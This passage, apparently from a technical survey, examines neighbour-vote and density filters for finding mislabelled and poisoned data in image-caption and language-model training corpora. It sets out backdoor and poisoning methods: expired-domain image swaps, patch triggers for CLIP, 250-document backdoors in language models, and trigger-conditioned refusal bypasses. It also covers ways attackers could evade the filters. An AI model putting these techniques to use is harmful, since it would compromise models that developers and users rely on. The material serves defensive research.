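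Each half has N = 2<sup>n/2</sup> settings, so an algorithm that found an orthogonal pair in N<sup>1.9</sup> steps would solve the puzzle in about 2<sup>0.95n</sup> steps. That would contradict SETH for long enough clauses. *Probabilistic Polynomials and Hamming Nearest Neighbors* (Alman and Williams, 2015) converts the orthogonal vectors problem into a search for the closest pair between two sets of bit strings, so a fast exact method for that search would also refute SETH. The paper gives an exact algorithm that is somewhat faster than comparing all pairs, but its advantage shrinks as the number of dimensions grows.

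*Hardness of Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search* (Rubinstein, 2018) extended the barrier to answers within a factor of 1 + ε of the smallest distance, for small enough ε. Faster algorithms were already known for looser approximations. The barrier was weaker for a filter, which looks for neighbours within a single set. For that case, *Algorithms and Hardness for Linear Algebra on Geometric Graphs* (2020) gives a SETH-based lower bound on running time of about N<sup>1.5</sup> for close approximations, compared with N² for two sets. For a billion examples, the two bounds differ by a factor of about 30,000.

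SETH is false. On 26 October 2026, OpenAI announced an algorithm that solves these puzzles, for any fixed clause length, in time 2<sup>o(n)</sup>, so the exponent grows more slowly than n. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) followed with a second algorithm. The theorems about neighbour search are still valid, but they all assume SETH, so they no longer rule out a faster method.

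Lance Fortnow's blog post *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) points out that a consequence of SETH can be true even though SETH is false. Chukhin (2026), in *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth*, explains that a fast algorithm for orthogonal vectors would solve satisfiability quickly, but a fast algorithm for satisfiability isn't known to help with orthogonal vectors. The conjecture that orthogonal vectors takes nearly N² steps is still open.

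The evidence for that conjecture is now weaker in some ways and stronger in others. Fischer (2026), in *The Hyperclique Hypothesis is False*, refuted another conjecture that had supported the hardness of orthogonal vectors in moderate dimensions. However, *Quadratic-Time Barriers from Self-Referential SAT* derives a similar barrier from a new hypothesis. Chukhin proved, without assuming any hypothesis, that circuits with a fixed number of layers need nearly N² gates for the problem, although ordinary programs are not restricted to a fixed number of layers.

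None of this affects how anyone should filter a corpus today. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that OpenAI's algorithm tries every possibility unless the puzzle has at least 2<sup>131071</sup> variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. A faster exact search might also save little, since reducing N² to N<sup>1.99</sup> would cut the work for a billion examples by only about a fifth. SETH concerned the worst possible data and exact or nearly exact answers, while graph indexes already work well on real embeddings when a few misses are acceptable.

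### Almost everything removed is clean

The second problem is rarity. Suppose a filter removes 99% of poisons and wrongly removes 0.6% of clean examples, the rate for Deep k-NN in its original collision test. If a share π of the corpus is poisoned, the filter's precision against poisons is

$$\text{precision}=\frac{0.99\,\pi}{0.99\,\pi+0.006\,(1-\pi)}.$$

A corpus of a billion documents could contain 250 poisons, the number that was enough in the language-model experiments by Souly and colleagues, or 0.01% poison, which Huang and colleagues describe as enough to backdoor CLIP.

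| | 250 poisons | 0.01% poison |
|---|---|---|
| Poisons in the corpus | 250 | 100,000 |
| Poisons removed | about 248 | 99,000 |
| Clean documents removed | 6.0 million | 6.0 million |
| Precision | 0.004% | 1.6% |
| Poisons left | 2 or 3 | 1,000 |

In the first case, only about one in 24,000 removed documents is poisoned. Perfect recall would hardly change this, because it would remove only two or three more poisoned documents. For half the removals to be correct, the filter could remove at most one in every four million clean documents.

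The case with higher precision is more dangerous because 1,000 poisons get through the filter. Precision depends heavily on how common poisons are, so it is a poor measure of how safe the filtered corpus is.

Low precision also makes it hard to tell whether anyone has attacked the corpus. A random sample of 1,000 removed documents would contain on average 0.04 poisons in the first case and 16 in the second. The total number removed doesn't help either, because 248 extra removals are too few to distinguish from the ordinary variation in a count of six million. People could check all six million by hand in about eight working years, at ten seconds each, but professional annotators missed most altered images in the test described in the first section.

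Removing only the documents that two filters both flag would raise precision. If the filters' errors were independent, this rule would remove only 36,000 clean documents and still catch about 245 of the 250 poisons, for a precision of 0.7%. In practice, both filters are likely to flag many of the same unusual clean documents, so the gain would be smaller. The rule would also miss any poison that only one filter can detect.

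### When low precision is affordable

A filter can have very low precision against poisons and still be useful, because real corpora also contain accidental labelling mistakes. If 3.3% of labels are wrong, as in the test sets mentioned in the first section, a billion examples include 33 million mistakes. A filter that caught 99% of them and wrongly removed 0.6% of the rest would have a precision of about 85% against bad labels of any kind, even though almost none of the examples it removed were poisons.

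Losing the 0.6% would probably also do little harm in itself if the losses are spread evenly. A corpus of a billion examples would shrink to 994 million, and a class of 250 would lose one or two. In the collision test, Peri and colleagues measured an accuracy of 74.6% after Deep k-NN and 74.5% after a control that removed a random 10% of the images. This is limited evidence that random losses are harmless, because they had first trained the network on clean data and only fine-tuned it on the filtered set.

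The retest by Han and colleagues suggested that the filter tends to remove the same unusual clean images each time. If so, running it on each new version of a data set would keep excluding the same kinds of example.

### Rare but correct examples

An average loss of 0.6% can include the complete loss of many small classes. Suppose a billion examples belong to a million classes, and the class sizes follow a common pattern in which the second-largest class is half as big as the largest, the third-largest a third as big, and so on. The largest class then has about 69 million examples and the smallest about 69. With k = 150, the filter deletes any class of up to 75 examples that sits inside one larger class. About 80,000 of the classes are that small. If each of them sat inside one larger class, the filter would delete them all, which would remove 8% of the classes but only about 0.6% of the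 data.

The filter can also remove unusual examples of common classes. Suppose a set of film reviews labelled "positive" or "negative" includes 1,000 in a dialect that uses "wicked" as praise. Of these, 900 are positive and 100 negative, but the encoder places all of them among negative reviews in standard English. The filter removes the 900 correctly labelled positive reviews and keeps the 100 negative ones. This is worse than removing all 1,000, because the dialect now appears only in negative reviews, and a model trained on them may well learn that "wicked" is an insult.

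Overall accuracy would not reveal this. If a dialect makes up 0.01% of a test set and the model's accuracy on it falls from 90% to zero, accuracy on the whole set falls by 0.009 percentage points.

The available evidence on rare groups comes from small data sets. What happened to the pilots with heart rhythm disorders in Kuncheva's study could happen unnoticed to a much smaller group in a web corpus. It is still uncertain how often this happens and how much it harms large models. The tests by Peri and colleagues and by Han and colleagues used CIFAR-10, where all ten classes are the same size unless the experimenters change them, so the 0.6% figure may be too low for data with many rare classes.

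Copying the examples in small classes, as Peri and colleagues did, would enlarge a web corpus enormously, but dividing each vote by the size of the neighbour's class has a similar effect. With k = 5,000, a malamute's nearest neighbours might be the other 249 malamutes in a class of 250 and 4,751 huskies from a class of 10,000. The malamute votes then total 249/250, or 0.996, and the husky votes total 4,751/10,000, or 0.475, so the filter keeps the example.

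This weighting helps poisons only if their label is rare. If an attacker plants 250 huskies labelled "malamute" and the corpus has no real malamutes, the poisons get the same weight as the real malamutes did, and the filter keeps them. If the corpus already has 100,000 malamutes elsewhere, the 249 votes together count as only 0.0025, and the filter removes the poisons. The weighting therefore protects small classes but leaves them easier to attack.

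A defender could also limit removals to a fixed share of each class, or send flagged examples from small classes to a specialist instead of deleting them. With 80,000 small classes, a specialist could check only a sample of the flagged examples.

The best way to find out whether a filter harms rare groups is to train one model on the filtered corpus and another on a corpus with the same number of examples removed at random from each class. Any difference between the models on a rare dialect or an unusual kind of photograph would then come from which examples the filter removed. To test for the loss of whole classes, the random removal should instead be from the whole corpus, regardless of class. Both comparisons need a test set with enough examples from each rare group, which someone has to collect and label separately because a random sample of the corpus would contain hardly any.

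## Can it work on image-caption pairs, which have no class labels?

A nearest-neighbour vote works only if labels can match exactly, and captions almost never do. Two photographs of huskies might have the captions "sled dogs in the snow" and "our Luna on her first walk". Both are right, but a filter that treated captions as labels would count a disagreement, as it would for nearly any two images in a web collection.

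The defender can measure how far apart two captions are instead of checking whether they match. The filter then tests whether an image's caption is close to the captions of similar images. This requires a text encoder as well as an image encoder. CLIP has both, and it is trained to place each image close to its own caption and away from other captions.

### LEMoN's score

Zhang, Balagopalan and colleagues (2025) used this idea to build LEMoN, a detector for wrong captions. For an image x with caption y, LEMoN combines three measurements, all of which normally use cosine distance (1 minus the cosine similarity).

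1. **Image and caption.** Measure the distance d(x, y) between the image and its own caption.
2. **Captions of similar images.** Find the k images most like x, and average the distances from their captions to y. Call this s<sub>n</sub>.
3. **Images of similar captions.** Find the k captions most like y, and average the distances from their images to x. Call this s<sub>m</sub>.

The score is a weighted sum, and a high score marks a suspicious pair:

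$$s=d(x,y)+\beta\,s_n+\gamma\,s_m.$$

Both averages give some neighbours more weight than others. If x<sub>j</sub> is the j-th most similar image and y<sub>j</sub> is its caption, then

$$s_n=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} d(y,y_j)\;e^{-\tau_1 d(x,x_j)}\;e^{-\tau_2 d(x_j,y_j)}.$$

The first exponential reduces the weight of neighbours far from x. The second reduces the weight of neighbours whose own captions fit badly, since those captions may be wrong too. With the default values τ<sub>1</sub> = 0.1 and τ<sub>2</sub> = 5, a neighbour at distance 0.7 from its own caption gets 2.7 times the weight of one at 0.9, while distance from x makes almost no difference.

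Suppose one photograph of a dog is 0.7 from its caption, which is about a dog, and another is 0.8 from its caption, which is about a cat. Every neighbour is 0.2 away, and its image is 0.7 from its own caption, so each neighbour has a weight of about 0.03. The captions of similar images are 0.3 from the dog caption and 0.8 from the cat caption. The images with similar captions are 0.3 from the first photograph and 0.7 from the second. With the default β = γ = 5, the correctly captioned photograph scores 0.79 and the other scores 1.02. Including the neighbours more than doubles the gap between the two, from 0.10 to 0.23.

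For class labels, the distance between two labels is 0 if they match and 1 if they don't. Without the exponentials, s<sub>n</sub> is then the share of neighbours with a different label, so LEMoN includes the ordinary disagreement score as a special case.

Zhang and colleagues also derived how well the neighbour terms should work. Suppose a share ζ of a caption's nearest captions have the same meaning, and a share p of these neighbours belong to the wrong image. Let Δ be how much farther apart unrelated images are than equivalent ones, on average. If distances are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and ζ is the same for every caption, the formula for s<sub>m</sub> without its exponentials reduces to

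$$\text{AUC}=\Phi\!\left(\zeta\,(1-p)\,\frac{\Delta}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{k}{2}}\right),$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With k = 30, ζ = 0.5 and Δ = σ, the AUC is 0.88 when 40% of the neighbours have wrong captions and 0.58 when 90% do.

### How much the neighbours help

The tests covered four data sets with class labels (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, miniImageNet and Stanford Cars) and four that pair images with text. Flickr30k and MSCOCO pair photographs with captions, mmIMDb pairs film posters with plot summaries, and MIMIC-CXR pairs chest X-rays with radiology reports. In the main tests on the image-text sets, the researchers replaced 40% of the texts with text from another example that shared a category or a noun, so the wrong text was often plausible.

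The LEMoN paper compares its method with twelve others. Three train a model on the suspect data: AUM, confident learning and Datamap, which flags examples that the model predicts with low confidence throughout training. Four use neighbours: Deep k-NN, the two versions of SimiFeat, and Discrepancy, which uses the neighbours of a caption's neighbours. Two use CLIP directly, one to measure the distance between image and caption and the other to predict a class. LLaVA, VDC and CapFilt use larger models to assess whether a caption fits its image.

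On datasets with class labels, LEMoN's AUC was up to 3.4 percentage points higher than any other method's that needs no training on the suspect data. AUM scored higher on CIFAR-100, with 92.3% against LEMoN's 90.8%. The next table gives AUC in per cent for the image-text data.

| Method | Flickr30k | MSCOCO | mmIMDb | MIMIC-CXR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep k-NN vote on groups of captions | 71.1 | 76.6 | 61.2 | 62.9 |
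| Image-caption distance alone | 94.8 | 93.8 | 85.1 | 64.1 |
| LEMoN's two neighbour terms alone | 83.2 | 86.1 | 67.5 | 64.7 |
| LEMoN, default settings | 93.6 | 92.0 | 84.3 | 66.3 |
| LEMoN, tuned | 94.5 | 95.6 | 86.0 | 70.4 |
| CapFilt, trained on correct MSCOCO captions | 98.6 | 99.3 | 82.7 | 49.7 |

The method in the first row is the closest to an ordinary disagreement filter. It sorts the captions into 100 groups, treats each group as a class and takes a vote. This was far worse than comparing each image with its own caption, except on X-rays.

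The order is reversed on three of the four data sets with class labels, all except miniImageNet, where the labels of similar images alone give a lower AUC than the image-caption distance. On CIFAR-10, the labels give an AUC of 98.1%, against 92.2% for the distance. This is probably because similar photographs usually have the same correct class but can have very different correct captions.

LEMoN's advantage also depends on tuning. The tuned version used a validation set in which the wrong texts were known, and 100 to 500 examples were enough. With the default settings, LEMoN did worse than the image-caption distance alone on three of the four data sets.

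Filtering improved models that write captions, but using neighbours added little to filtering by image-caption distance alone. The researchers removed the 40% of pairs with the highest scores and fine-tuned a captioning model on the rest. They then measured BLEU-4, which is based on how many of the model's short word sequences also appear in human captions. On MSCOCO, LEMoN raised BLEU-4 from 35.0 to 38.0, about the same as training only on correct captions (37.9). On Flickr30k, it raised BLEU-4 from 27.9 to 29.5, compared with 31.0 for training only on correct captions. Filtering by distance alone gave 37.8 on MSCOCO and 29.6 on Flickr30k.

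LEMoN found more real errors in the original MSCOCO data. Among the 200 examples each method ranked most suspicious, 25.5% had wrong captions with LEMoN, against 19.5% with the image-caption distance. The margins of error are about six points each, so the difference could be chance. With either method, most of the flagged captions were acceptable.

Results on web data were mixed. Zhang and colleagues trained a CLIP model on CC3M (Conceptual Captions), about three million image-caption pairs from the web, then trained a new model on only the million pairs with the lowest LEMoN scores. The new model averaged 10.8% accuracy over 15 image tasks, compared with 14.1% for the model trained on the full data. The loss of two-thirds of the data probably explains much of the drop, but they did not train a control model on a random million pairs. On DataComp, another web collection, a model trained on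 the best 3.5 million of about 10 million pairs averaged 16.8%. In earlier work, a model trained on somewhat more data, without filtering, averaged 13.2%.

### How an attacker gets images into a web collection

LEMoN's tests covered wrong captions but no deliberate attacks, and image-caption datasets collected from the web are easy to attack. Many of them list web addresses with captions instead of storing the images. Users download the images later, so whoever controls an address by then decides which image they get.

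An attacker can gain that control cheaply by buying expired domains. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, calculated that $60 a year would have bought control of at least 0.01% of LAION-400M or COYO-700M. On the day COYO-700M came out, 0.1% of its images were already on expired domains that cost less than $1,000 in total.

The researchers tested whether people still download such collections by buying six expired domains from each of ten data sets and logging the requests, returning an error instead of an image. They counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They found no evidence that anyone had used the attack.

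Someone who buys a domain controls the image but not the caption, so Carlini and colleagues looked for captions that already named the class they wanted and swapped the images in their own copy of LAION-400M. Swapping 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the collection, made the model misclassify the targeted image 60% of the time.

Publishers can prevent such swaps by listing each link with a cryptographic hash, a short code that changes if the file changes at all. Six of the data sets now include hashes. Unlike a neighbour filter, a hash doesn't depend on an encoder. But it also rejects harmless changes, such as resizing. In LAION-400M, about 183 million of 408 million images had measurably changed by August 2022, and a hash would have rejected them all. It also can't detect images poisoned before the publisher listed them.

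### How few poisons a contrastive model needs

CLIP learns by contrastive training, which pulls the embeddings of an image and its caption together and pushes mismatched pairs apart. *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* (Carlini and Terzis, 2021) shows how an attacker can use this to plant a backdoor. To make the model classify any image with a small patch as "basketball", the attacker adds the patch to many different images and gives them captions that mention basketball. The attack works better when the captions vary, because training could match the images to a single caption by moving that caption's embedding, but with many captions it is easier to move the embeddings of the patched images.

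On CC3M, a backdoor attack using 300 poisoned pairs among three million succeeded 50% of the time. An attack to make the model misclassify one chosen image succeeded 40% of the time with only three copies of that image, each with a false caption.

Three hundred poisons had about the same effect on the embeddings whether the training set had 50,000 examples or three million. After training, pairs of images with the patch had an average cosine similarity of 0.78, compared with about 0.1 for pairs of ordinary images. The poisons therefore lie close together, which would help them outnumber clean examples in a nearest-neighbour vote.

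### A density score instead of a vote

Huang and colleagues found a way to use this grouping against the attacker. Their filter is a density-based outlier score, not a disagreement filter, so it does not check whether captions agree. It has four steps:

1. Train CLIP on the suspect data.
2. Compare each image with a random batch of 2,048 pairs, using the embeddings of both images and captions.
3. Find the image's 16 nearest neighbours in the batch and calculate an outlier score.
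4. Remove the images with the highest scores, and train a new model on the rest.

The encoder has to be trained on the suspect data because it will place triggered images apart from clean ones only once it has learned the trigger. If an encoder trained on other data did not respond to the patch, it would place a patched image of a dog among the other dog images, at an ordinary distance from its neighbours.

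The small batch also matters. Dead links left Huang and colleagues with only 2.3 million of CC3M's pairs, so a poisoning rate of 0.01% means 230 poisons. In a search of the whole collection, a poison's 16 nearest neighbours would probably all be other poisons. But a batch of 2,048 contains 0.2 poisons on average, so a poison is usually alone in its batch and its neighbours are distant clean examples. Splitting the data into random shards breaks up planted groups in the same way.

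The simplest score is the distance to the k-th neighbour, or k-dist. The simplified local outlier factor (SLOF), from the first section, divides this by the same distance for each neighbour and averages the ratios. The dimensionality-aware outlier score (DAO) also raises each ratio to the power of the neighbour's local intrinsic dimension:

$$\text{DAO}_k(q)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{o\in \text{NN}_k(q)}\left(\frac{k\text{-dist}(q)}{k\text{-dist}(o)}\right)^{\text{LID}(o)}.$$

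If q's distance is 1.2 times as large as a neighbour's and the local dimension is 10, that neighbour contributes 1.2 to SLOF and 1.2<sup>10</sup>, or about 6.2, to DAO. The number of examples within a given distance grows as that distance to the power of the dimension, so DAO's exponent turns SLOF's comparison of distances into a comparison of densities.

The table shows detection AUC on CC3M with a ResNet-50 image encoder. The last column gives the attack's success rate after removing the 10% of pairs with the highest DAO scores and retraining.

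| Attack | Poisoned | Success before | k-dist | SLOF | DAO | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small patch | 0.01% | 100% | 99.8 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 0% |
| Small patch, captions unchanged | 0.07% | 95% | 96.8 | 97.1 | 97.1 | 0% |
| Colour filter | 0.1% | 79% | 99.5 | 99.6 | 99.6 | 9.6% |
| Slight warping | 0.1% | 84% | 99.8 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 0.5% |
| Faint overlaid picture | 0.1% | 76% | 99.8 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 0.6% |
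| Repeating pattern | 0.1% | 67% | 99.7 | 99.7 | 99.7 | 0.2% |
| Trigger from an image generator | 0.1% | 98% | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.9 | not reported |
| Three triggers, one target | 0.1% | 80% | 99.6 | 99.7 | 99.7 | 0.6% |
| Three triggers, several targets | 0.1% | 75% | 98.5 | 98.7 | 98.8 | 15% |
| One chosen image, no trigger | 0.01% | 100% | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 0% |

Plain distance does almost as well as the other two scores. After filtering, the retrained models' ImageNet accuracy stayed within about one percentage point of its previous level, which was only 16% to 17% because CC3M is small. Some of the removed images were useless anyway, such as placeholders that read "this image is no longer available".

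A filter with an AUC close to 100% can still remove many clean pairs. To catch 95% of the patch poisons, SLOF had to flag 0.25% of the clean data, or about 5,700 clean pairs for 219 poisons. When the captions were unchanged, it had to flag 11%, or about 260,000 clean pairs.

Scoring all of CC3M took 15 minutes on four A100 GPUs, compared with 11.2 hours for Cognitive Distillation, an earlier backdoor detector. This excludes about 100 GPU-hours to train the encoder and about another 100 to retrain on the cleaned data. A company that would train the model anyway needs roughly one extra training run.

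Detection was less reliable when the image encoder was a vision transformer. The AUC for k-dist fell to 78% for three triggers with several targets, and poisoned pairs with unchanged captions were even harder to detect (see the section on embeddings). Huang and colleagues suggest filtering with a ResNet-50 even if the final model uses a different design.

### The birthday cake

With this filter, Huang and colleagues also found the accidental birthday-cake backdoor described in the section on embeddings. Some of the cake pictures were among the highest-ranked images in the original CC3M. The dataset contains 798 of these pictures, more than twice as many examples as Carlini and Terzis needed for their backdoor.

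Random batches matter here too, because each cake picture has hundreds of near-copies in the whole collection, which would make its distance to the 16th neighbour tiny. A batch contains fewer than one of these copies on average. A search for near-duplicates would also have found the pictures, without training a model.

Huang and colleagues also ran their trigger search on their own CLIP model, where the recovered cake pattern worked 92% of the time. Two control searches for "great white shark" produced patterns that worked 45% and 13% of the time. The comparison is not quite fair, because the cake search started from a real picture of the cake and the shark searches started from random values.

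### Larger attacks and varied triggers

A density score should fail once a batch contains more than k poisons, because a poison's k nearest neighbours can then all be other poisons. Huang and colleagues tested this with the patch trigger.

| Poisoned | Poisons in an average batch | k | k-dist AUC | SLOF AUC | DAO AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.2 | 16 | 99.8 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| 0.1% | 2 | 16 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
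| 1% | 20 | 16 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| 5% | 102 | 16 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.7 |
| 10% | 205 | 16 | 95.4 | 63.0 | 64.9 |
| 10% | 205 | 256 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |

The scores worked better than this argument predicts. At a 5% poisoning rate, a poison has about a hundred others in its batch, yet all three scores still ranked nearly every poison above the clean images. Being alone in the batch therefore cannot fully explain the result, and the poisons must also be farther from one another than clean images are from their neighbours. At 10%, SLOF and DAO broke down with k = 16 but recovered with k = 256, which is more than the number of poisons in the batch.

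An attack that large is unrealistic for a web collection. In the study of expired domains, $1,000 would have bought about 0.05% of LAION-400M.

Poisons with matching captions are a more practical threat, because someone who buys an expired domain can easily make them. If a caption already mentions bananas, the attacker can supply a photograph of bananas with a patch in the corner. The image fits its caption, so LEMoN would be unlikely to flag it. DAO's AUC for poisons with matching captions was 97% on CC3M but only about 90% on CC12M, a larger web collection, and 89% on RedCaps, which consists of image-caption pairs from Reddit.

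### Attackers who know about the filter

Huang and colleagues tried one attack designed to evade their score. They let the attacker change the training process to add a penalty whenever a poison's SLOF was high. The poisons became slightly easier to detect. Their explanation is that the penalty hides a poison only among the examples in one batch, and the filter draws different batches.

That test provides little evidence about attackers who can only add data, such as someone who buys a domain. Such an attacker could plant decoys, harmless images with a faint version of the trigger, to fill the space around the poisons. Huang and colleagues did not test this. To average 16 per batch, decoys would have to make up 0.8% of the collection, which is about 18,000 images for CC3M and 3.2 million for LAION-400M. Even that might not be enough, since 5% poison did not defeat the filter.

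The attacker might instead use a trigger that many clean images already contain, such as a common watermark. Those images would fill the neighbourhood with no extra effort from the attacker, but they would also weaken the link between the watermark and the attacker's target.

LEMoN's neighbour terms would be easier to evade. If 30 or more poisons have the same trigger and similar captions, and the encoder groups them together, each one's neighbours have captions like its own. But extra poisons cannot change the distance between a poisoned image and its own caption unless the encoder was trained on them, in which case training has already reduced that distance.

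To catch an attack, LEMoN therefore needs an encoder trained on other data, while the density scores need one trained on the suspect data. For accidental errors, LEMoN can use either. On the X-rays, using a CLIP model trained only on the corrupted data raised LEMoN's AUC from 70% to 77%, because random mistakes have no common pattern for the model to learn.

The 2026 TraceGuard test, described earlier, gives more direct evidence of how well comparing neighbours works under attack. The filter compared each image's neighbours with those of its caption. It caught nearly all ordinary poisons but failed against some attackers who knew how it worked.

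## Can it work on the text that trains language models?

A disagreement filter can compare an image with its caption, but most of the text that trains a language model comes from web pages, which have neither captions nor class labels. A defender who wants to use the filter on this text has to choose something else to act as the label.

No one appears to have published a test of a neighbour label vote on a pretraining corpus or on a set of instructions and responses. The closest evidence comes from neighbour votes on safety labels and from tests of other detectors on instruction data. For most of the attacks below, a vote's likely performance is therefore inferred from the attack's design.

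### What could serve as a label

Developers pretrain a language model on web text, then fine-tune it on smaller sets of instructions, responses and human judgements. A judgement such as "safe" or "harmful" is an ordinary class label. If a reply marked "safe" has neighbours marked "harmful", either an annotator made a mistake or the encoder failed to capture a difference that matters. A refusal to explain how to pick a lock and instructions for picking one share a topic, so an encoder that mainly captures topic would place them close together.

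In instruction data, the filter could treat the response as the caption and check whether similar instructions have similar responses. But good responses to similar instructions can differ. "What is 17 × 23?" and "What is 17 × 24?" need different answers, and two good poems about autumn may not share a phrase. A defender could instead reduce each response to a category, such as "refuses" or "complies". A disagreement then has a clear meaning, but the filter can detect only the kinds of attack that the defender thought of when choosing the categories.

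Web pages often carry a topic or quality tag from an automatic classifier. The classifier works from the same text as the encoder, so when a page's tag differs from its neighbours' tags, this mostly shows that the classifier is inconsistent near the border between two tags. A page of false claims about cars still has the correct topic tag, "cars", so checking the tag does not reveal the false claims.

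The next words could also serve as the label, since a language model learns by predicting them. The filter would find similar passages and check whether they continue in the same way. "The capital of France is" nearly always has the same continuation, but "She opened the door and" has thousands, so disagreement suggests an error only where there is one right continuation. The filter would also need a lot of storage, about 400 terabytes to hold a 768-number embedding for each of the 260 billion tokens in the largest corpus that Souly and colleagues used.

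A related check that takes less computation uses the model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts a piece of text. *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023) tested this by training a model with 3 billion parameters on data that included 100 poisoned examples with wrong labels, then removing the examples with the highest loss. Discarding 6.3% of the training set removed half the poisoned examples. The filter worked less well after long training, because by then the model had learned the poisoned examples too and their loss was low.

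### Neighbour votes on safety labels

Of these substitutes, only annotator judgements have been used in a published test of a neighbour vote. *Unmasking and Improving Data Credibility* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) applied the ranking version of SimiFeat to 11 sets of labels for training harmless language models. It used a general-purpose sentence encoder and replaced suspicious labels instead of deleting the examples.

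| Data | Contents | Labels flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Civil Comments | about 2 million online comments, with labels for seven kinds of harm | 2.2% to 5.7% |
| SafeRLHF | over 300,000 prompts with two responses each | 4.5% |
| BeaverTails | over 300,000 prompts and responses | 7.0% |
| Red-Team | about 40,000 conversations | 12.4% |
| Harmless | over 42,000 pairs of conversations | 15.1% |

The average over the 11 sets was 6.2%. Zhu and colleagues call the flagged labels errors, but people checked only a sample from one set, the toxicity labels in Civil Comments. In-house annotators reviewed 1,000 flagged comments and 1,000 unflagged ones. They judged 189 of the unflagged labels and 415 of the flagged ones to be wrong, which is a precision of 41.5%.

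The paper reports that the method detected 68.7% of the errors, which is 415 out of 604. That is not its recall on the whole data set, because flagged comments made up half of the sample but only 4.8% of the data. Weighting the two groups by their real sizes gives

$$\text{recall}\approx\frac{0.048\times0.415}{0.048\times0.415+0.952\times0.189}\approx0.10.$$

By this estimate, about 20% of the labels were wrong, and the method found about a tenth of them. Many of these "errors" are probably differences of opinion. Zhu and colleagues counted a comment as toxic if roughly 30% of its original annotators had called it toxic, and the in-house annotators may have used a stricter or looser standard.

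The recheck is also evidence against automatic relabelling. Changing all 1,000 flagged labels would have corrected 415 and spoiled 585. Most of the new errors would have come from changing "non-toxic" to "toxic". The annotators agreed with only 342 of the 903 changes in that direction, compared with 73 of the 97 changes from "toxic" to "non-toxic".

The flags were still useful for deciding what to check first, since a flagged label was about twice as likely to be wrong as an unflagged one. Zhu and colleagues estimated that checking only flagged comments would save about 90% of the human work in finding missed toxic comments, assuming that only 3% of comments had this error. At the overall error rate in their own recheck, the saving would be closer to half.

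Classifiers trained on the new labels scored better on the rechecked comments, with F1 rising from 47.3% to 53.9% for BERT and from 41.3% to 55.2% for GPT-2, two older language models. Some of this gain may have come from the extra "toxic" labels, which would make a classifier call more comments toxic and so miss fewer toxic ones.

### Preferences are not class labels

The Harmless data had the most flagged labels, but many of them were not mistakes by annotators. The annotators had compared two conversations and chosen the less harmful one. Zhu and colleagues split each pair and labelled the chosen conversation "harmless" and the other "harmful". If both were harmful, the chosen one was wrongly labelled "harmless" even though the annotator had chosen correctly.

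Splitting the pairs is especially bad for a neighbour vote. Most pairs differ only in the last response, so a conversation's nearest neighbour is likely to be the other conversation in its pair, which always has the opposite label. By the method's estimate, the original labels were no better than chance, and a BERT classifier trained on them was 49.7% accurate.

A defender could keep each pair of responses together and compare annotators' choices across similar pairs. If annotators usually chose a refusal over detailed instructions for making a weapon, a pair with the opposite choice would stand out. This would need an encoder that represents how the two responses differ as well as the topic they share.

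### A near-constant number of documents

Pretraining attacks are harder to describe in terms of labels. Souly and colleagues found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to implant the gibberish backdoor at every model size they tested. Those documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. A larger corpus therefore does not protect the model by diluting the poison, and it makes the base-rate problem worse for any filter.

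Each poison began with an extract from an ordinary document and ended in gibberish. If an encoder responded mainly to the gibberish, the poisons would lie near one another and other damaged text, and all of this text would probably be tagged "low quality". The vote would not flag the poisons because their tags would match their neighbours', but an ordinary quality filter could remove them all. If the encoder responded mainly to the opening, the poisons would lie among ordinary documents. A quality classifier that made the same mistake would tag them "high quality", like their neighbours, so the vote would not flag them either. In both cases, the vote would add little to the quality filter.

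A vote is better suited to the fine-tuning experiments, where each example could be labelled "refuses" or "complies". Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless they contained a trigger. The attack's success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the amount of clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. If the encoder ignored the trigger, a poisoned request would lie among ordinary harmful requests labelled "refuses", and the vote could remove it.

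In these data sets, however, the vote would be close to a tie, because each contained equal numbers of refusals and poisons. The other clean examples were harmless requests with helpful answers, so any among the neighbours would vote to keep the poison. A defender could fix this by adding more refusals of the same kinds of request. But if the encoder responded to the trigger, the poisons could still group together and outvote the refusals.

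Souly and colleagues left data filtering to future work. They did find that further pretraining on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor.

### Comments that survive the ordinary filters

Developers already filter web text heavily, so a neighbour vote matters only for poisoned text that survives those filters. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated how often a comment posted on someone else's web page would end up in a training corpus. They copied 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and replaced existing comments with planted text. They then ran the pages through the text-extraction and filtering tools from Dolma 3, an open pretraining corpus.

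| Stage | Share that passes |
|---|---|
| The page has comments | 3.4% |
| The planted comment survives text extraction | 71.9% |
| The page passes rules on length, symbols and repetition | 28.8% |
| The page passes the English-language filter | 40.4% |
| The page passes the quality filter | 47.1% |
| All stages | 0.13% |

Removing duplicate documents made no difference, presumably because each comment was on a different page. The last three filters kept 7.2% of pages with their original comments and 5.5% of pages with planted comments. Graf and colleagues did not consider that difference significant, so the filters seem to have rejected most pages for reasons unrelated to the poison.

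At a rate of 0.13%, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned ones into a corpus. That rate is still about twice Wikipedia's share of the documents in Dolma 3, which is 0.067%. The comparison with the 250 documents of Souly and colleagues favours the attacker, because their poisons averaged 1,680 tokens, while the planted comments averaged 37.5 words.

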